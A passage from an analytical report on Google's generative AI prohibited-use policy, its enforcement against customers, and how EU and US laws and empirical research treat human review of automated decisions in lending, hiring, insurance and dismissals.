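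The insurer could argue that marking a claim as refused is an action and not content. As worded, the clause covers generating or distributing content that makes decisions, and Google says in its agent terms that an agent's actions "are not Generated Output". The defence is weak, because the agent normally has to generate text or instructions to reach its decision, and the email it sends is certainly content. Google could have avoided the problem by extending the clause to actions, as OpenAI did in its November 2026 edition.

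That sentence is probably meant mainly to limit Google's costs. Google promises to defend customers if the output of certain paid services infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. Because an agent's actions are not output, this promise doesn't cover them. Even for output, it would be little help to an insurer accused of wrongly refusing a customer's claim, since that complaint isn't about intellectual property.

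### The older clause in Google's medical policy

A hospital that cannot use Google's general models for clinical work might use the company's medical models instead. The separate policy for those models, which Google last modified on 14 November 2024, uses the 2023 wording of the automated-decision clause.

That policy does not ban clinical use as such, although the models' separate terms of use also apply. If a model recommends sending a patient home and a doctor makes the decision, the hospital has the same doubt other customers had under the 2023 text about whether the policy prohibits decisions that a person reviews.

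The policy also applies to "Model Derivatives", which presumably include a version the hospital has adapted to its own records. It prohibits the unlicensed practice of a profession under two headings, illegal activities and misleading content. Google's general policy has no such line. A hospital with licensed doctors can easily comply with this part, unlike a start-up that offers diagnoses without them.

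### From detection to suspension

Google describes its enforcement separately for different groups of customers. For businesses on Google Cloud, the fullest account is in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, part of Google Cloud's abuse monitoring guidance as of 23 November 2026. The enforcement process has four steps.

1. Automated classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, look for signs of abuse.
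2. If something suspicious needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts. It keeps them for up to 90 days in the region the customer has chosen, and does not train models on them.
3. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them.
4. If the customer does not fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening, Google may suspend or end its access to the AI platform or to Google Cloud services.

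Google added the contract term behind this process, section 4.3 of the Terms of Service, on 17 October 2024, exactly two months before the rewrite. Enforcement for Cloud customers had therefore already changed, which makes Google's claim that the rewrite did not change enforcement easier to believe.

#### Which customers Google monitors

Google may log prompts only for customers on its standard online terms, and by default it exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement. In September 2025, it also exempted customers who paid by invoice. By August 2026 it had dropped that exemption, but customers could still use a form to ask Google not to log their prompts. The November guidance no longer mentions the form for Google's ordinary models.

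The remaining exemption is important for automated decisions because large banks, insurers and government agencies decide the most cases and are probably also the most likely to have a Master Agreement. The reseller Carahsoft has published a version of the agreement for public bodies, which still requires the agency to ensure that its use complies with the terms. Such an agency must follow Google's rules just as a small lender must, but Google is less likely to see its prompts.

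Customers on the standard terms cannot rely on encryption to keep flagged prompts private, because Google does not encrypt these logs with the customer's own keys. Nevada's employment agency said that the state controls the keys, but the type of contract could still determine whether Google's staff could ever read part of a claimant's file.

#### Warnings and lost access for ordinary users

The process is similar for users of the consumer services. Google says on its help page that it notifies users in the product or by email after it confirms a violation. Repeated violations may lead to limits on the user's generative AI products, the whole Google account, or both. Users can appeal through a link in the notice.

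Google described a milder practice on 30 November 2026, after a developer complained that he had lost access to his Google account. According to NDTV Profit, Google said that a system for detecting hijacked accounts had suspended his account by mistake and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. It said that when users of Gemini or Antigravity, its AI coding tool, break the prohibited use policies, its "standard approach" is to warn them and then disable only that service, leaving their email, photos and files available.

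The two descriptions do not quite match, because the help page still allows Google to restrict the whole account. But "standard approach" allows exceptions, so Google may restrict whole accounts only in the worst cases, such as those involving child abuse material.

The statement was about people who use Gemini and Antigravity through a Google account, so a bank on Google Cloud should not rely on it. The Cloud guidance allows Google to cut off other Cloud services as well as the AI platform. If the bank also runs its website and payment systems there, it could lose those along with its tool for assessing loans. That threat gives the bank a strong reason to answer Google's questions, but Google may hesitate to carry out something so drastic against a major customer.

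#### Where Google can act on suspicion

For some rules, Google has given itself the right to suspend a customer before confirming anything. The automated-decision clause is not one of them.

| Rule for Cloud customers | Effect of human supervision | Suspension on suspicion under the Service Specific Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Automated-decision clause | Lifts the ban | No |
| Ban on clinical use | None | No |
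| Ban on services likely to reach under-18s | None | Yes |
| Ban on using output to build rival models | None | Yes |
| Conditions for the money-laundering service | Required, by trained staff | Yes |

Moving quickly makes sense when children may be at risk. But copying Google's models mainly hurts Google, while a hospital's misuse of one can hurt a patient. There is a reasonable case for going more slowly with hospitals and benefit agencies, because people depend on their systems and a sudden suspension could delay care or payments. Still, the money-laundering service shows that Google can require trained human reviewers and also penalize violations quickly.

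None of these penalties helps people who have already received a bad decision. If Google cut off a lender for refusing 300 loans without supervision, the applicants would still have no loan. Google's terms do not require the lender to reopen their cases or tell them what happened.

### What Google could see of a breach

The classifiers are unlikely to detect an unsupervised decision. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models through a programming interface, automated systems look for violations such as hate speech, harassment, and sexually explicit or dangerous content, none of which appear in a loan application.

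Even if something did flag the application, Google's reviewer might see the applicant's income and debts but not whether the model answered "approve" or "decline". In section 20(h), Google promises not to store generated output outside the customer's account without permission, and the process for its ordinary models mentions logging prompts but not responses.

Google does log responses for a few powerful models. In November 2026 these included a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer limits on cybersecurity work, and some models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A reviewer would see from a response what the model recommended, but not what the lender's staff did with it.

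Google would have to look beyond the model to find that out. Under section 3.1 of its Terms of Service, Google Cloud may investigate a potential breach by reviewing the customer's applications, data or projects. How much it would learn depends on where the customer's staff work.

If a lender runs its whole loan system on Google Cloud, its records might show that an officer opened a file at 14:02 and confirmed the refusal at 14:09. They might also show that someone confirmed 300 refusals in one minute, which would be good evidence that nobody read them. If the lender instead sends the model's answers to a system in its own offices, the records on Google's side end with those answers.

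Agents could make breaches easier to detect. When an agent sends the refusal, the decision and the action can both happen on Google's platform, so an investigator may be able to check whether the workflow stops for a person's approval. An approval step doesn't prove that anyone considered the case, but its absence would be a reason to ask whether a person reviewed the decision.

Google can also ask the customer for an explanation, which is probably the most useful step for this rule, since a lender knows who reviews its refusals. But the lender could name an employee who hardly looks at them, and neither the policy nor the generative AI terms require it to keep records of reviews. Google does require evidence from customers who install its software. They must give it a detailed written report on their usage within 30 days of a reasonable request, which helps Google check that they are staying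 within their licence. A similar duty to report how many refusals staff had reviewed and how many they had overturned would make the rule much easier to enforce.

The limits on logging protect applicants' privacy, but they also make it easier for a careless lender to escape Google's notice. Loan files and benefit appeals contain bank statements, medical details and family histories, which most applicants would not want a technology company's staff to read. Reports that give totals without names would reveal much less about applicants than logged prompts do.

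Currently, an investigation would most likely have to begin with a complaint, a news story or an employee who speaks up. Public agencies are more exposed to such scrutiny than private companies. Nevada's officials, for example, approved their contract publicly, and reporters questioned the system long before it was due to decide real appeals.

### No known action over automated decisions

There is no known public case of Google warning, restricting or suspending a customer for breaking the automated-decision clause, in either its 2023 or 2024 version. Klyman likewise found that Google had disclosed no enforcement of the policy by May 2024.

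The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that Google has never acted. Under Google's process, a case can end when an employee contacts the customer and the customer changes its system, and neither side has to announce it. The developer who lost his account in November 2026 wanted publicity to help him get it back. A bank warned about its loan refusals would want to keep the warning quiet, since the news could prompt refused applicants to sue.

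## What the law asks of the supervising human, 2023 to 2026

A company can satisfy Google's automated-decision clause and still lose before a regulator or a court. Unlike Google, lawmakers in the EU, California and Colorado have specified what a supervising human must know, see and be able to do.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 does not require harm, so it can also cover a mortgage that a model grants on its own, which Google's clause would normally permit.

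*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions. A company may leave a decision entirely to a machine if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. A company that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

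Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part before the decision is made, because the decision is then not solely automated. Otherwise, the company needs an exception and usually has to make human intervention available afterwards.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities last revised in February 2018, an employer cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk give the model's rejections a token review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they indicate how a regulator is likely to judge a company's reviewers.

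The UK has since written part of this idea into statute. Its replacement for Article 22 (*Automated individual decision-making*) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK also allows such decisions more readily than the EU does, as long as the company provides safeguards and the decision does not rest on sensitive data such as health records.

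### When a credit score is already the decision

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 for the first time, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks.

A bank had refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

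If that were right, OQ would have been stuck, because the bank had made the decision and only the agency could explain the score. The court saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 this way. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

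The court did not set a percentage of refusals at which a bank draws strongly on low scores. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 people with low scores clearly does, but it is much less clear whether one that refuses 60 does. The judgment also did not make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful. The court sent the case back to Wiesbaden for the judges there to decide whether a German exemption allowed it, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

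Among Google's customers, the SCHUFA judgment matters most to those who sell scores or rankings to others. Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on a Google model, and employers reject nearly everyone the tool ranks low. The ranking itself may then count as the decision, even if the software company assumes that only employers make decisions, and the company may need one of the three exceptions. Google is further removed from the decision than SCHUFA was, because its customer normally chooses the data and the question.

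The judgment is less directly relevant to a bank that runs its own model and employs the loan officer, since the court was considering separate companies. To judge whether the officer's role is a formality, a regulator could still look at how often she follows the model. A high rate of agreement would not prove that it is, because a careful officer would also follow a good model most of the time.

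### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, approaches the human from the other direction. Its Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, and as summarised in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

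- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The second item concerns only awareness of automation bias, and a reviewer who understands that bias well can still accept a bad recommendation.

Article 26(2) separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for businesses, calls a stop button the minimum. It recommends that a recruiting tool let staff override any automatic rejection and record all decisions.

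An employer using a hiring system has to comply with both Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. A well-trained overseer who watches the system and can override a rejection when something seems wrong might satisfy Article 14. But if nobody considers a particular applicant, her rejection may still be a solely automated decision under Article 22.

The Act's list of high-risk uses partly overlaps with Google's seven fields. It includes hiring, creditworthiness, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It omits home insurance and private tenancies, whereas Google's clause names insurance and housing without such limits.

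The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until December 2027, a European bank has no legal duty to meet Article 14. The postponement did not affect the GDPR.

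### Hiring tools in New York City

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring and promotion tools. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

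The law does not require anyone to review a rejection. Human involvement affects only whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiter gives the score the same weight as an interview can therefore avoid the audit. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

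### California's three-part test

The California Privacy Protection Agency came close to adopting a much stricter rule. Its March 2024 draft (CPPA, 2024) treated a system as automated decision-making technology if a human reviewer used its score as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. Under that draft, the rules could have applied to a lender's system even if a loan officer read every file.

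After broad criticism, the agency narrowed the definition in May 2025. It now covers technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the test for human involvement, which has three parts. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
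2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The CPPA kept this definition to the end of the process. In *FSOR Appendix B*, it defended the definition against one commenter who wanted the rule to mention AI explicitly again and another who thought it was still too broad.

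The automated-decision duties apply from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must notify people beforehand and explain the decision on request. It must also let them opt out, although it can often offer an appeal to a human instead. The rules do not ban fully automated decisions.

If the reviewer passes all three parts, these duties do not apply. The final definition leaves out decisions with human involvement, as the law firm Manatt explains in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. This exemption gives businesses a good reason to employ a competent reviewer, but the people whose cases are reviewed lose their right to notice, so an applicant may never learn that a model recommended rejecting her.

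The second part is the hardest for a business that wants fast reviews. An employee who sees only a score and a recommendation has not analysed the other relevant information, however qualified she is. But the agency set no minimum time, so a business could still argue that a brief look at the whole file was enough.

The rules also leave out some decisions that Google's clause covers. They apply only to businesses under the state's privacy act, so they don't cover an unemployment agency, and their final list of significant decisions doesn't include insurance.

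### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. State senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new bill, called the old one "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

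Colorado legislators dropped the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the requirement for annual impact assessments, and the duty to report problems to the attorney general within 90 days. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes the new law as narrower, but says some of its duties apply more directly to individual decisions and may be harder to put into practice.

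#### Why a human reviewer does not remove the duties

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when a system "materially influences" a decision in a field such as employment, housing, lending or insurance. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Having a loan officer make the final decision does not exempt the lender. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that companies would usually have no reason to buy a tool whose output had no influence.

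A company may be able to avoid the law's requirements if a reviewer examines every output alongside the applicant's information and applies her own judgement. The law firm ZwillGen says the company might then argue that the system did not materially influence the result. The state's Department of Law made this argument harder in its draft rules of 6 October 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains that the draft presumed influence whenever a decision-maker saw a score or ranking and the decision matched it, even for a manager who had interviewed every candidate and read their files.

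The presumption is harsh on a manager who would have chosen the same person anyway. But the company can show how the manager decided much more easily than a rejected candidate can, so it makes sense to ask the company for evidence. For example, it could have managers record their own view before they see the score.

Speakers disputed this at a public hearing on 26 October. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some wanted the rule to depend on whether the decision-maker had relied on the output, while others supported the presumption. They also discussed whether to judge a later review by its quality and independence or by whether the reviewer changed the outcome. The second measure would be poor, because a reviewer who upholds a correct refusal has done her job.

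#### Notice first, human review on request

A company must tell people about the system before using it, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The affected person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful human review", which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

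The statute defines that review in more detail than any other rule covered here. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, such as the applicant's payslips, and have enough information to understand the output's limits and the main factors behind it. She must also "not default to the system output". This last requirement addresses automation bias most directly, but it is difficult to prove from a signature how she reasoned.

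In Colorado, this human review happens only after the decision, and only if the person asks. A lender could have its model refuse loans automatically, publish the notices, and have a trained officer handle requests for review. That could satisfy state law, but Google's clause does not make clear whether later review counts as supervision. Colorado's requirements for what the reviewer does are much stricter than Google's, though Google may require the human to act earlier.

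Colorado also requires companies to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to show compliance. The maker of a system intended for these decisions must tell its customers how to use, monitor and, where applicable, review it. This duty could apply to Google if it contracted to build such a system for a Colorado company, but not merely because a customer used a general-purpose model for these decisions without Google's knowledge.

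#### A chatbot exception that depends on a usage policy

The Colorado law has an unusual exception that depends partly on the wording of a usage policy. Its definition of automated decision-making technology excludes a chatbot that gives people information or recommendations, provided the chatbot is not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and is subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its output in them.

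Google's 2024 text does not seem to meet the second condition, because it permits decisions that are supervised or do no material harm. The 2023 text would have come closer if it was a flat ban. A company that puts a chatbot on its website can meet the condition by writing its own stricter policy. Even without the exception, a chatbot that plays no part in consequential decisions would not trigger the law's main duties.

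#### When enforcement can begin

The law's main duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The Department of Law adopted final rules in November 2026. They include provisions on loan servicing, debt collection and when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. A company preparing for January needs to check the adopted rules rather than rely on the October draft.

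Enforcement may start later because the developer xAI has challenged the law in federal court. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The law gives affected people no right to sue.

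The department has also said that the attorney general will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and its key terms are undefined. He asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. His concern about timing was reasonable, since companies had only weeks to train reviewers under the final text.

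### California's law on dismissals

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He shared its author's concerns but considered the rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, a narrower version of the vetoed bill. Unions sponsored it, and the state's chamber of commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The new law covers only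 the discipline and dismissal of employees, starting on 1 July 2027.

According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person cannot corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to make the decision.

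This law gives the reviewer unusual power. Most of the other rules require that she be able to change the result, but here her finding bars the employer from using the output, even if her boss disagrees. The employer could still dismiss the worker on other grounds. The law also sets no requirements for her training or independence, so the employer could choose someone who rarely finds fault.

When an employer tells an employee about the decision, it must also give her a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. The notice names a person she can contact to challenge the decision, but it doesn't give her a right of appeal.

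The law does not define "primarily," so an employer could claim that the score was only one of several factors. But once someone has shown that the employer used the system to discipline a worker, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This burden of proof may matter more than the fine of $500 per violation. Earlier versions of the bill would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed that right, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law.

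### Twelve dismissals in three minutes

Suppose that in August 2027 a large delivery company in California uses a Google model to rate 600 drivers it employs. The model recommends dismissing 12. For each one, a manager sees a score, the words "persistent late deliveries", and buttons to confirm or reject. She has been told to reject any recommendation that looks wrong. She spends 15 seconds on each and confirms all 12.

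The company has a good argument that it complied with Google's clause, because the manager approved every harmful decision before it took effect and could have stopped any of them. The recruiter, by contrast, checks only a fraction of her employer's rejections.

The dismissals still violate Senate Bill 947. The company relied primarily on the model, and the manager did not corroborate its output because she saw neither the delivery records nor the drivers' files. At $500 per violation, the company could owe $6,000, a small sum for a large company.

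She also fails the second part of California's privacy test because she did not analyse the other relevant information. The system therefore counts as automated decision-making technology, and the company owed the drivers notice before using it. In Germany, a regulator could treat her clicks as a token gesture and the dismissals as solely automated.

The company complied with the clause about automated decisions, but by breaking the law it also broke the ban on illegal activity in Google's policy, which is the stricter rule in its case.

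Now suppose the manager spends 20 minutes on each of the 12 drivers, or four hours in total. The delivery records support 11 of the recommendations. The twelfth driver was late because his van kept breaking down, and his supervisor had reported the breakdowns twice. The manager finds the output misleading, so the company may not use it to dismiss him. The other 11 receive the written notice with their dismissals.

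The table compares the rules that could apply to such a reviewer and to the people she reviews.

| Regime | Competence | Information | Authority to change the result | Notice to the affected person | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's clause, since December 2024 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None | None |
| GDPR, Article 22, since May 2018 | Required under regulators' guidelines | All relevant data, under the guidelines | Required under the guidelines | Required for solely automated decisions | Human intervention and a right to contest, if the company relies on consent or a contract |
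| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Competence and training | Enough to understand the system and interpret its output | Power to override, reverse or stop | Required for listed uses | No appeal, but often a right to an explanation |
| New York City, enforced since July 2023 | None | None | None | Ten business days before use | May request an alternative process, which the employer can refuse |
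| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Must know how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Required | Before use, if the reviewer fails the test | Often an alternative to an opt-out, if the reviewer fails the test |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Training | Primary evidence, the system's limits and the main factors | Power to approve, modify or override | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable |
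| California Senate Bill 947, from July 2027 | None | Underlying data or other supporting evidence | An adverse finding bars use of the output | With the decision | None, but a person to contact and a description of the data |

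## Whether human supervision catches bad decisions

Google's clause and the newer laws protect the people affected by a decision only if the human supervisor notices and stops bad recommendations. Most of the research suggests that people do this unreliably, although some ways of organising the work help.

### Green's review of 41 policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green compared these demands with studies of how people use such systems and concluded that people cannot reliably meet any of the demands.

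One reason is automation bias, the same tendency that worried a critic of Nevada's system. It causes two kinds of mistake. A loan officer might overlook a forged payslip because the software raised no alert, which researchers call an omission error. She makes a commission error if she follows the software's recommendation to refuse a loan even though the payslips in front of her contradict it. Experts make both mistakes too, and training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

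People also make outcomes worse by overruling machines when they shouldn't. In several parts of the United States, judges had full legal authority to reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They often did, so more people stayed in jail. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Green's second argument is that oversight rules can legitimise a bad system. An agency can point to human checks to defend an algorithm that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. If someone is harmed, the agency can blame the person who did the checking. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The system's suppliers and the police chief both blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds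 the people who chose the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

He would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. A bank doesn't need public approval for its loan software, so this part of his argument applies less directly to most of Google's customers. But being told that an officer reviews every refusal can reassure a bank's directors much as it reassures legislators, and Google doesn't ask for evidence that the officer catches bad decisions.

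The review predates today's language models. Green also names at least one exception to his conclusion. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Some supervisors barely look at the decisions they are meant to check. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

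The system, known as PXDX, flagged claims that didn't match a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. Cigna had drawn up the list more than a decade earlier, and the software was not generative AI. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one of them said it took 10 seconds to do 50.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. He also said no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

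If the former employees are right, Cigna's process had several features that lawmakers ask for. The reviewers were doctors, they had the authority to decide, and they signed before the denial took effect, but they lacked information and time. A customer that used a Google model in a similar process could name a human supervisor for every denial, though Google's ban on clinical use might still prohibit it.

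One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician, and the test had confirmed that he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Few patients appeal. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PXDX denial. Across insurers, customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to PBS. ProPublica, citing a congressional inquiry, reported a higher rate in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older people. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80 per cent of those appeals. The first reviewers evidently got many cases wrong, although the other refusals may have been sounder,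 since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

### Reviewers who did read the files

Employers may take more care than Cigna did. In one survey, 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected no one without human review, according to a press release from the University of Washington (2025). Researchers at the university tested how well such reviews work when the tool is racially biased.

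In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people recruited online completed 1,526 usable screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was an unqualified decoy. Anyone who avoided the decoy therefore had to choose either two white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others.

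Participants showed no significant racial preference when choosing on their own, but they largely copied the simulated model when given its recommendations. For well-paid jobs, a moderately biased model favoured white candidates about 74 per cent of the time, and participants did so 75 per cent of the time. Participants chose a white majority in 90 per cent of cases when the model recommended only white candidates, and in 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white candidates. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices substantially.

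These participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their answers. When candidates were equally good, following the model was a reasonable way to choose between them. Each person saw only four tasks, so a pattern that was obvious in the totals could look harmless in a single task. The experiment is therefore better evidence of bias between similar candidates than of whether a reviewer would notice that a model had misread a qualification. Still, real recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates, and some have less than a minute per CV. Writing for Brookings, the researchers concluded that rules requiring a human in the loop do not go far enough.

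*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The 528 members of the public who served as applicants had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen person had done more sums or repaid more.

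About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. Both models were random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, rather than language models. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

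The professionals didn't defer much to either model. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They would mostly have earned more by always following the model, although it had been trained on the same pool of applicants, which probably made it look more accurate than it was.

The generic model still changed whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias, but a nationality bias remained. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

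Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not find automation bias. The Washington participants copied a biased model closely, while the European professionals often ignored theirs, and neither group prevented the discrimination. A high rate of disagreement is therefore poor evidence that supervision works, since bank officers who overrule a model in 45 per cent of cases may be judging independently or just inconsistently.

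### What people add to a model

These experiments tested whether people resist bias. A broader body of work measures whether they make better decisions with a model than without one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations to compare accuracy in one experiment with quality in another. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. That second gap was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as loan officers do.

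The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the better one. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

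Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. For example, someone who recognises a bird can see that the AI has misidentified it, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. This is a problem for Google's clause, because companies often buy a model when they think it will outperform their staff.

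Newer experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.53, but in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by an average of 0.35. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and people checked only a small part of that work, so some individual results may be wrong. The experiments also varied so much that the averages cannot predict how a particular bank's officers would do.

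The best argument for human supervision comes from comparing it with people deciding alone. When a benefits agency introduces a model with human review, it often replaces a system in which officials worked without a model and made mistakes too. The new system should make better decisions on average, even if the model alone would have done better still. But averages do not show who is affected by the remaining errors. A lender can become more accurate overall while wrongly refusing more people, if it avoids enough bad loans.

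### Bias in current language models

A supervisor has fewer biased decisions to catch if the model is less biased. The moderate bias in the Washington experiment came from tests in which three language models built for tasks such as search ranked CVs with white-sounding names higher. Newer models behave differently when researchers ask them to screen applicants.

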